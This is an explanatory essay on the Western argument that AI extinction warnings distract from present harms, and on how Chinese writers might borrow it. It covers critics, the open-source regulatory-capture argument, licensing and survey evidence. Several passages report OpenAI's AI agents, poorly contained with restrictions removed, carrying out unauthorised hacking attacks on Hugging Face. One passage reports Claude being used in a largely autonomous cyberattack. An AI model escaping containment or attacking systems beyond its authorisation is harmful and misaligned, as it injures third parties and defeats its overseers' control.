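# Chinese use of the Western argument that AI extinction talk distracts from present harms

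## The Western argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms

Since 2023 a number of Western researchers have argued that warnings about extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) draw public attention and regulation away from harm that AI already causes, and that the companies that build AI benefit. Extinction risk, also called existential risk, is the risk that advanced AI kills all humans or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The people who make this distraction argument mostly study fairness, labour and corporate power. The present harms they have in mind include discrimination, exploited labour, surveillance, fraud, job loss and pollution.

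Chinese scholars, journalists and commentators have heard the same warnings, and some of them respond in terms much like those of the Western critics. This resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, because a person can find extinction talk overblown without having read any American critic of it. Distinguishing borrowing from independent agreement takes some knowledge of who the Western critics are and what exactly they claim.

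### Two letters in 2023

The dispute reached a wide public through an open letter dated 22 March 2023 and published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The Institute called on all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter. It had more than 1,800 signatures by 31 March, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, and eventually over 30,000, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024).

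The first footnote of the Institute's letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the environmental costs and biases of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Four of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, responded on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media to distinguish them from real ones, which their paper had proposed. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, in a statement quoted at length in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

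PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* lists three dangers that the four authors considered more pressing. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale to make products that enrich a few. They also said synthetic media were spreading, reproducing oppression and endangering the supply of reliable information, and that power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. They objected to the Institute's longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a key moral priority of our time. They denied that the race to build larger systems was inevitable, since companies were choosing to run it for profit. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* sums up their demands of regulators as transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices.

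The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. In its list of frequently asked questions, the Institute also acknowledged discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to labour. The two sides disagreed about which problem to put first and whether the fear of extinction was itself doing damage.

A second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, followed on 30 May. Its single sentence ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as "a global priority". More than 350 people signed it, Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, including the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. This gave the critics some of their best material, since people warning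 of the danger were also building the technology. But Ya-Qin Zhang, a dean at Tsinghua University, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed too, so a Chinese writer who dismisses the statement as a Silicon Valley manoeuvre would also have to explain why Chinese scientists supported it.

### The main critics

Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's ethical AI team until a conflict over the *Stochastic Parrots* paper ended her time there in 2020. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington who holds that language models produce fluent text without understanding it.

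Kate Crawford, author of *Atlas of AI* (2021), studies AI as an industry that runs on minerals, energy and cheap labour. In 2016 Crawford argued in the *New York Times* that fears of superintelligent machines were a distraction from existing inequality, before the letters that made this argument famous. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has written with Sayash Kapoor on exaggerated claims about AI in the newsletter AI Snake Oil. The philosopher Émile Torres was a longtermist before coming to regard the doctrine as dangerous.

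### What the argument claims

These critics agree with one another less than people assume, because the distraction argument contains several claims that writers tend to conflate. The claims are that extinction from AI is speculative, that AI is already causing harm, that attention is limited, that companies gain prestige and lighter regulation from the fear of extinction, and that this fear rests on longtermist ideology.

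Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, go furthest in calling extinction speculative. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American in early 2024, they call rogue machines a "fantasy" and compare ChatGPT to an enormous Magic 8 Ball, the toy that gives vague answers to any question. They also argue that much of the evidence for greater abilities came from company laboratories, and that nobody could check OpenAI's claims about GPT-4 while the company kept its training data secret. Their complaint about secrecy was fair, but the comparison with a toy is much less convincing now. *It's Time to Investigate the AI Labs* (Newport, 2026) recounts a long series of unauthorised hacking attacks by OpenAI's own AI agents, which the company had disclosed by September 2026. Newport does not believe in superintelligence either.

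Narayanan and Kapoor make a milder claim. They treat AI as a "normal" technology that, like electricity, can change a great deal (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They reject the habit, common to optimists and pessimists, of treating AI as something like a separate species.

As for the harms already here, Hanna and Bender list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that helps employers underpay their staff. Narayanan and Kapoor are more methodical. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* they set an existing problem beside each fear in the pause letter:

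- Against floods of machine-made propaganda they set people's readiness to trust wrong answers. The news site CNET drafted 77 financial articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41 of them.
- Against the loss of all jobs they set artists whose work companies took without payment, and workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT for less than two dollars an hour.
- Against loss of control over civilisation they set chatbots that already leak confidential details, and assistants that attackers could hijack.

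Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that such harms exist. Their existence says nothing about extinction risk, however, since both can be real.

Calling extinction talk a distraction also assumes that the supply of ministers' time, newspaper space and grant money is nearly fixed, so that more for one danger means less for the other. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that science-fiction worries had "sucked up the oxygen" and diverted resources. Techdirt reported that Narayanan, on Twitter, called the long-term concerns valid but said that people had "strategically deployed" them to turn attention from present harms. Bristow and colleagues list the trade-off between the two dangers among the disputed points, along with whether work on extinction risk receives the larger share. Researchers have begun to test whether the trade-off exists.

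A product that might end the world sounds powerful. According to critics cited by Bristow and colleagues, this helps companies attract publicity, staff and investment, and influence regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "criti-hype" for criticism that inflates the thing it criticises. *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 *Nature* editorial on the AI Now Institute's website, argues that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete to build it, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry.

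Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* gives an example of the claim about lighter rules. Altman signed the extinction statement at about the time he was suggesting that the European Union's planned AI law might force OpenAI to leave Europe. That law dealt with copyright, privacy and police use of AI, which were all current issues. A company gives up nothing by endorsing action against a machine that does not yet exist. Critics often add that leading companies promote fear to get rules that burden smaller or open-source rivals, although this capture argument accuses the same companies of wanting more regulation.

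A company can profit from a fear that it sincerely holds, so profiting from extinction warnings does not prove a motive. University scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed the May statement, and they had no chatbot to sell. This is one reason why some critics explain the warnings by ideology. Torres told Popular Science, in *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, that longtermists had created the problem they now complained of. In Torres's account, they promoted artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with human-level abilities in every area, as the saviour of humanity. Billionaires believed them and companies started building it, and then the same people became alarmed at the speed.

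A writer can accept some of these claims without accepting them all, as Narayanan did in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan 2023), a reply to the May statement. The three grant that recent advances may have raised the chance of a rogue AI wiping out humanity, but deny that preventing it is a global priority. They argue that a "rogue human" could do great harm with AI's help long before a rogue AI could, and that the industry's proposed regulations would strengthen the people best placed to abuse the technology. They also argue that any signatory who thought present systems or their immediate successors might kill everybody should be shutting down data centres. Since nobody was doing so, they inferred that most signatories thought the danger some way off, and that more urgent harms should come first. This reasoning is sound if runaway AI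 is distant, but for anyone who expects it within a few years, preventing it is the more urgent task.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut whose work the pause letter also cited, told Reuters that existing AI can worsen existential threats such as climate change and nuclear war because it influences the decisions people make about them. Dori-Hacohen shared the complaint that other risks lack "Hollywood-level attention" but did not treat existential risk as a fantasy.

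### TESCREAL and the objection to it

Torres and Gebru gave the claim about ideology its best-known form in the label TESCREAL. Torres explains the acronym letter by letter in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*:

- Transhumanism is the project of re-engineering humans into a superior "posthuman" species.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, in the late 1980s and early 1990s.
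- Singularitarianism is the expectation that technology, perhaps through self-improving AI, will outrun human comprehension.
- Cosmism looks forward to humans merging with machines and to minds that live on in computers.
- Rationalism is a community that grew up around the website LessWrong and tries to improve human reasoning.
- Effective altruism is a movement that seeks to do the most good with given resources, and an early funder of work on extinction risk.
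- Longtermism grew out of effective altruism.

Torres calls this a bundle because each movement grew out of earlier ones and many of the same people belong to several of them. A "TESCREAList" is anyone with links to more than one. The movements share a vision of a future of abundance, immortality and space settlement, and see AGI as the shortest way there. Torres says fear of extinction came later, when some believers began to worry that AGI might destroy humanity and the promised future with it. So the "doomers" and the "accelerationists", who want to build AGI as fast as possible, share a worldview but disagree about how likely AGI is to destroy humanity. Gebru and Torres also trace the bundle to Anglo-American eugenics. They write on DAIR's page for their joint paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that people building AGI use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

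Torres argues that longtermism leads to neglect of living people because future people could vastly outnumber them. Torres cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the future could hold at least 10^58 digital people. If each of them counts as much as a person alive today, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion is worth 10^58 × 10^−12 = 10^46 lives in expectation. On these terms, no harm to the about 1.3 billion people who live in multidimensional poverty could outweigh even a tiny reduction in extinction risk, and Torres thinks that someone who reasons this way could justify almost anything.

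Brennan concedes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label has a use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI research stopped, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants it sped up, share assumptions that an outsider would miss, much as Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. But Torres writes as if everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

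Brennan's more damaging point is that fear of AI depends little on longtermist philosophy. People who fear AI generally expect disaster within the lifetime of those now living, and they can want to avoid being killed in thirty years without caring about 10^58 digital descendants. The real disagreement is therefore about facts. Brennan also points out that Torres, one of the sharpest critics of longtermism, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has written that continued technological development makes a global catastrophe almost certain.

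The TESCREAL label is more useful as intellectual history than as a refutation, because where a belief comes from does not settle whether it is true. Bristow and colleagues note that even critics of TESCREAL are unsure how many AI developers accept it. The history also runs mainly through American internet communities and English-speaking philosophers, so it does not easily explain Yi Zeng's signature.

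### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Later versions of the argument concede more about future risk. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper by Müller and Spielkamp, was published by AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that monitors automated decision-making. Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously but criticise how longtermists reason about them. They argue that longtermists treat AGI as inevitable when it is one possible outcome of policy, and multiply guesses about unprecedented events as if these were measured frequencies. They add that longtermist priorities look neutral because everybody opposes extinction, yet the calculation behind them leaves out rights and dignity because it cannot express them. They also describe a path to disaster that they think longtermists neglect, in which human rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies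 fail to cooperate, and a divided world cannot deal with existential threats.

Critics argue that companies find the longtermist framing convenient because their profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. This argument works well against reasoning that multiplies small probabilities by astronomical numbers, but it has little force against someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in ten within a decade.

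In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that others had left laboratories with similar words, but this time important staff still at the company publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, a head of alignment research there, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

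Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University and a popular author, had been attacking such warnings since June under the name "doom trolling". PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026) brought the phrase to a television audience. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if AI companies believe their warnings, the only moral course is to stop at once and put everything they have into stopping the others. If they don't believe them, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. A company could reply that disaster is less likely with a careful developer in front than with a careless one. Newport mocks that reply in the Ford parody but doesn't answer it there.

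Newport's position had shifted by September. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate with horror and blames the companies' faith in salvation through technology. A day later, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport wrote that conversations with people connected to the companies pointed to sincere futurist belief as the main cause of the companies' recklessness. That counts against the idea that the warnings are only marketing. Newport still considers superintelligence many inventions away, but argues that chasing it causes harm. In Newport's account, OpenAI wanted to do well on a hacking test, so it gave agents dangerous tools, removed restrictions and contained them poorly, and the agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

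An attack by an escaped agent changes the argument more than Newport acknowledges. In 2023 the critics could contrast the harms of ordinary products with fears about imaginary ones. Such an attack is a present harm, and it comes out of the same experiments that alarm people who fear extinction. A regulator who restricted these agents would serve both groups, so the two concerns do not compete in that case.

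People still make the older form of the argument. In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Albergotti (2026) warns that people who blindly believe talk of extinction will miss real risks to the economy and society. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, an interview with Goodman (2026), Gebru applies the term "existential risk" to the heads of AI companies instead.

### Three ways a Chinese text can relate to the argument

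A Chinese article that plays down extinction and calls for action on present harms may have taken all of its argument from the Western critics, or none of it. Three categories cover the possibilities, and the example sentences below are invented.

A named citation credits the distraction argument to an identified Western critic or work, as in "Timnit Gebru argues that talk of human extinction keeps regulators from looking at the workers who label the data." An article that cites Gebru on racial bias in face recognition and elsewhere calls extinction remote does not qualify, because it does not credit her with the distraction argument.

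One Chinese version of the argument cites American media without naming the critics: "According to American media, some experts believe that the big companies talk about doomsday so that nobody asks about their present conduct." Readers learn that the criticism is foreign, but not why the critics make it.

A text counts as a parallel argument if it reaches a similar conclusion to the Western critics but neither credits them nor shows signs of borrowing from them, however closely its conclusion matches Gebru's or Bender's. For example, anyone who reads the news could write this: "Before we worry about machines destroying mankind, we should deal with the face-swapping fraud that is robbing the elderly today." A writer could easily notice independently that harms already exist and that companies profit from fear, but a mention of TESCREAL or "stochastic parrots", or an attack on longtermism,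 suggests that the writer has read Western sources.

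## How the argument relates to the defence of open-source AI

In 2023 another group in the West began to accuse technology companies of exaggerating the risk of extinction. They wanted to protect open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, often loosely called open source. They argue that companies spread this fear to burden their rivals with rules. This is the capture argument, named after "regulatory capture", which *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers.

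Three well-known proponents are Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain; the investor Marc Andreessen; and Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he first made the charge. All three build or fund AI and expect it to do great good, which sets them apart from critics like Gebru and Bender.

### The capture argument step by step

None of the three sets the argument out in full, but together they reason roughly as follows:

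1. AI will not wipe out humanity, or the chance is too remote to justify special laws.
2. Leading companies spread the fear anyway because they gain from it.
3. Frightened legislators pass rules on the technology itself, such as licences to train models.
4. Large companies can bear the cost of these rules, while small ones and people who give their models away cannot.
5. A few companies end up controlling AI, which is worse than the danger the legislators had in mind.

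In a June 2023 essay on the website of his investment firm, a16z, Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", arguing that a machine is not alive and so wants nothing. That reasoning has become less convincing now that AI agents pursue goals through long tasks, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face.

The essay is better known for its account of motives, which Andreessen takes from the history of Prohibition. As Fortune (2023) explains, the "Baptists" were devout Christians who truly believed that alcohol was ruining America, and the "Bootleggers" were criminals who stood to get rich if it became illegal. Andreessen thinks AI regulation has both kinds of supporter and that the Bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which politicians presented as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail". He says the same banks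 are now much larger. He therefore wants governments to deny big AI companies a protected cartel built on "incorrect claims of AI risk", in words quoted in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*

Ng is more concerned with particular laws. In October 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he called licensing AI a "massively, colossally dumb idea". A year later, in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Ng listed what people gain by spreading fear: companies get rules that burden their competitors, entrepreneurs impress investors with the power of their technology, and consultants find customers who need help complying with new rules. He also suggested that someone who wins praise for a mild warning will tend to make a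 stronger one next time. But he conceded that an individual's motives are hard to guess, and said that he therefore usually argues about what a policy would do.

In October 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture, Futurism reported. In a longer copy of his post, which appears in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*, he also accuses Hinton and Bengio of "giving ammunition" to people who want to ban open research.

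LeCun repeated the charge in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to carry out a cyberattack with little human help. When US Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation, LeCun told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". According to The Stack, he also accused Anthropic of scaring everyone with "dubious studies so that open source models are regulated out of existence". The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation.

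Security specialists had some reason to call the study dubious, since Anthropic published none of the technical traces that would let others check it or defend themselves. The incident also reflected badly on closed AI, because the hackers had used Anthropic's own closed model.

### Westerners who joined the two arguments

Critics have combined the distraction argument with a warning about closed models since at least March 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor called the pause letter a distraction and wrote that it played "right into the hands of the companies it seeks to regulate". They wrote in AI Snake Oil that fear of machine-made propaganda gave developers a perfect excuse for secrecy, and that OpenAI had used this excuse when it withheld details of GPT-4. They expected the letter's hype to lead to "models being locked down even more", which would make security flaws harder to fix. Narayanan repeated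 the warning in a Twitter post, which Techdirt quoted in *It’s Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking*.

By "locked down", Kapoor and Narayanan seem to have meant mainly that companies would hide their own models from outsiders. This is a weaker claim than LeCun's claim that companies want the law to abolish their open rivals. They came much closer to his view in June, when they wrote in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) that the lobbying for licences "can be seen as regulatory capture".

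Ng arrived at the combination from the other side in the same month. In the letter *Existential Risk?* (2023), Ng cites Bender's complaint that doomsaying distracts from real harms and, two items later in the same list, Andreessen's essay. Ng adds that time regulators spend on stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons is time not spent on rules for privacy, transparency and monopoly, which would cost technology companies money.

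So a Chinese writer who joins the two arguments is not the first to do so, and may have taken the combination from an American newsletter. Some people from both sides also signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023), including Deborah Raji and Abeba Birhane, who study bias and other harms in AI systems, and Ng and LeCun. The statement calls openness "an antidote, not a poison".

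### Shared premises and different remedies

People on both sides doubt that extinction is a serious prospect and distrust the companies that warn of it. These companies are accused both of avoiding regulation and of seeking it, and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, suggests how both could be true. She points out that OpenAI asks for regulation of artificial general intelligence, or of models above some threshold, "thus excluding everything that they already have out in commercial use". A company could want strict rules for future models that would leave its current products alone and also hinder new competitors.

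The two sides differ much more about what governments should do. Most fairness critics want stronger rules on data, labour and discrimination, which would also apply to open-weight developers. If a company trains a model on an artist's work without paying, the artist has the same grievance whether the company sells the model or gives it away.

Andreessen dismisses most concerns about AI's present harms. He counts "AI ethicists" among the people paid to be doomers, treats concern about bias and misinformation as a route to censorship, and denies that AI will cause mass unemployment or greater inequality. He believes existing law already forbids every proposed bad use of AI. He also considers Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk, which makes him an awkward ally for a Chinese writer. Ng and LeCun are more moderate. Ng lists bias, job losses and concentrated power among AI's real risks,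 and LeCun says he supports "product regulations".

Some critics of corporate power distrust the defence of open source. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, argue that making models free to download does little to spread power, because only a few companies own the computing power needed to train large models or run them for many users. They note that Meta called its LLaMA-2 model open source although the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, said it was not. While the European Union was drafting its AI Act, companies that open models supposedly threaten were among the loudest lobbyists for an open-source exemption. Widder and colleagues therefore suspect a kind of capture in the campaign for openness too.

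### A licence to train very large models

In 2023, Altman asked Congress to create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to Brookings.

The capture argument fits licensing laws best. OpenAI can use its sales to pay for the lawyers, tests and delay that a licence involves, but a university group that gives its model away has no sales. Withdrawing a licence also works only for closed models, because a regulator can order OpenAI to switch off a model it hosts but cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. A cautious agency might therefore refuse to license open release at all.

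Kapoor and Narayanan add that the licensing law would work for a few years at most, after which too many people could afford to train a model of the forbidden size. Falcon, one of the best open models in June 2023, took 384 graphics processors 60 days to train, which would cost roughly $800,000 at the cheapest cloud price they list. Costs were also falling quickly. Training an image classifier to a given standard had become 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019.

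They also say that licensing would concentrate the market, which seems to conflict with the claim that nobody could enforce it. Both can be true if honest developers obey the law and dishonest ones ignore it. For the most advanced models, the cost of training may be a bigger obstacle than any licence. An economist at an American think tank told Wei and colleagues that the worry about regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs.

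Someone who makes the distraction argument would object that the same law covers too little, because a program that unfairly rejects job applicants, or a face-matching system that leads to a wrongful arrest, can be small enough to need no licence. Both sides might therefore oppose the bill, but they would disagree about lowering the threshold to cover products already on sale. That change would answer West's complaint, but it would also put many more small and open developers under the licensing agency.

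Supporters of licensing have made such an offer. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Encode Justice back a tiered licensing system meant to address both present harms and future threats. A critic concerned with fairness could consider it, but Ng could hardly accept it.

### Disclosure of training data and audits for bias

The fairness critics have asked all along for something close to a law that would make every developer disclose its training data and submit to independent audits for bias. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, responded to the pause letter by calling for more transparency about training data, Techdirt reported. Writing on AI Snake Oil in the same month, Narayanan and Kapoor, who had rejected licences, called for compulsory transparency reports from companies that make generative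 AI.

It is unclear whether the capture argument counts against such a law. People can support the law without fearing extinction, so the claim about frightened legislators doesn't apply, and only the complaint about compliance costs remains. Ng made that complaint about the EU's AI Act in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023). He praised the Act's treatment of uses such as sorting job applications, but objected to "onerous reporting requirements" for developers of the underlying models, including those who plan to release them openly. By the same reasoning, he could accept a bias audit of a hiring product but oppose a bias audit of the general model it uses, while Andreessen would probably oppose both.

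Ng's distinction has some merit. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, points out that one developer can build a scam-call operation on an open model while another builds a nurse-advice hotline on the same one. An audit of the model alone would not distinguish the two uses. Widder and colleagues, who are critical of the industry, likewise say that code and documentation cannot show exactly how a model will perform in a given context. But a company that builds a hiring product on someone else's model cannot disclose training data it has never seen, so the duty to disclose that data has to fall on whoever trained the model.

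The law would burden some open developers more than others. The Open Source Initiative's definition of October 2024 requires developers to release information about their data along with code and parameters, according to Paris, Moon and Guo (2025). Developers who meet that definition have already done much of what the law requires, unlike those who release only the parameters. The law might also disappoint its supporters. In a law review article, Ho (2024) warns against adopting disclosure, licensing or auditing before checking that they are technically and institutionally feasible.

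### Replies to the capture argument

A warning can be true even if the people giving it profit from it. Proponents of the argument partly concede this. Andreessen says the "Baptists", who sincerely believe the warnings, may be right and still serve as cover for the "Bootleggers", who stand to profit from regulation. In October 2023, according to VentureBeat, LeCun declined to accuse technology leaders of lying and said he thought some of them were "genuinely worried".

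Independent researchers give the same warning. Business Insider (2023) reported that Hinton told Ng he had left Google to speak freely about the danger, and that this did not fit Ng's "conspiracy theory". But in Storyboard18's *“Godfather of AI” Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks*, Hinton calls the story of the honest scientist who had to leave a "myth". He says he left because he was 75 and could no longer program well, though leaving did let him speak more freely. A better example is the October 2023 proposal by Hinton, Bengio and 22 other experts that companies devote a third of their AI research budgets to safety, which would be expensive for the incumbents that the warnings are said to help.

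LeCun can reply that sincere scientists still help the lobbyists. Perhaps they do, but then he has to show that the scientists are wrong about the danger, and the companies' motives are not evidence that they are.

Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that attackers find weaknesses more easily in an open model, and that its developer cannot repair copies already in other people's hands. Bengio accepts that open release may do more good than harm while models are weak, because it lets academics study them, but wants elected governments rather than company heads to decide when that has changed. Krikorian answers that a closed laboratory can cut off only its own customers, and that two million open models are already on Hugging Face. This is a good reason to doubt that restrictions would work, but it does not make the models any safer.

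The accusation of self-interest also applies to those who make it. Meta gave models away and Andreessen invests in AI companies, so both stood to gain from lighter rules. Wei and colleagues question whether corporate figures, including Andreessen and LeCun, are sincere when they accuse others of regulatory capture. They interviewed 17 policy experts in early 2024, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or no rules, and only three mentioned companies using regulation against competitors. The sample is small and mostly American, but it suggests that the form of capture LeCun describes was not policy specialists' main worry.

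Ng's letters also weaken the claim that extinction talk leads to restrictive laws. In *Keep Open Source Free!* he reports that talk of extinction tends to make senior US officials roll their eyes. The American faction he describes as willing to slow open source feared that the country's adversaries would use it for military or economic advantage.

In June 2026 Ng accused Anthropic of using "safety" to hinder competitors, because it had restricted the use of its new model, Claude Fable 5, for building rival systems. Ng's *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* also reports that the US government then began to require a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use the model. Anthropic switched the model off for everyone, so if it had hoped that fear would bring it protection, the result was the opposite.

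The capture argument is stronger as a warning about how legislators write rules, since a law that addresses a real danger can still entrench the largest companies. Whether a given law does so depends on its text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), complains that people attack one American bill for "killing open source" even when told that in practice it places no restrictions on open models and imposes expensive requirements on closed laboratories. Mowshowitz had not yet read the bill, but if that description is right, the companies bearing its costs are the ones that should benefit according to the capture argument.

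## Evidence on whether extinction talk distracts and whether it is hype

A Chinese writer who adopts the distraction argument also adopts two factual claims. The first is that talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms, or the attention and money they receive. The second is that the AI abilities behind the fear of extinction are hype. Researchers have tested the first claim, mostly on Americans. The second was plausible when the critics made it in 2023, but much of it is now out of date.

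### Three survey experiments

The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They recruited 10,800 people through the online survey platform Prolific, in three rounds between February and June 2024. The first round had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice.

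In each round, one group read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, along with the opening lines of the articles. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If extinction talk distracts, people who had just read about catastrophe should give present harms lower ratings. The table shows how much their ratings of present harms changed. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

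| Rating of present harms | Round | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction from what the distraction argument predicts, though only the first is statistically clear. The exception, a drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms, is just short of statistical significance and did not reappear in the third round, which had more participants. The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first round and 0.25 in the third, on the five-point scale, so the lack of distraction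 is not simply due to people ignoring what they read.

Participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophes, regardless of what they had read. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally, even though a catastrophe could end humanity. Some may not have taken the catastrophe literally, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the impact ratings as evidence for either side.

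A larger problem is that ratings don't force anyone to choose. A participant can rate both discrimination and extinction nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with time for one bill has to pick between them. The earlier rounds also included a ranking task and a petition, which are closer to a real choice, but the article's conclusion rests on the ratings. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a weak substitute for years of news coverage. By 2024, the control group had also lived through a year of extinction warnings.

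The experiments therefore show that ordinary American and British readers can worry about extinction and present harms at once, but they cannot show how legislators divide their time, what foundations fund or which stories editors drop. Hoes stated the conclusion more cautiously in the University of Zurich's press release than in the article's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Hoes seems unlikely to favour the people who fear extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* criticises Hoes for calling their concern "sci-fi doom" when announcing the result on social media.

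### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, deal with the institutions that the experiments leave out. They are mostly philosophers, and they restate the distraction argument as two premises and a conclusion. According to the first premise, talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
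- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they advocate self-regulation.
- It lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to aim their laws at AI that may exist one day.

The second premise is that if extinction talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. It follows that extinction talk does distract, so anyone who disagrees has to reject a premise. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

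Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains this more simply than extinction talk does, because its success both attracted investors and alarmed people. They add that a richer industry could spend more on both present harms and extinction risk. They also point out that tobacco and energy companies dominated debates about their own products for decades by playing down the danger, so an industry's executives do not need to warn of extinction to be influential.

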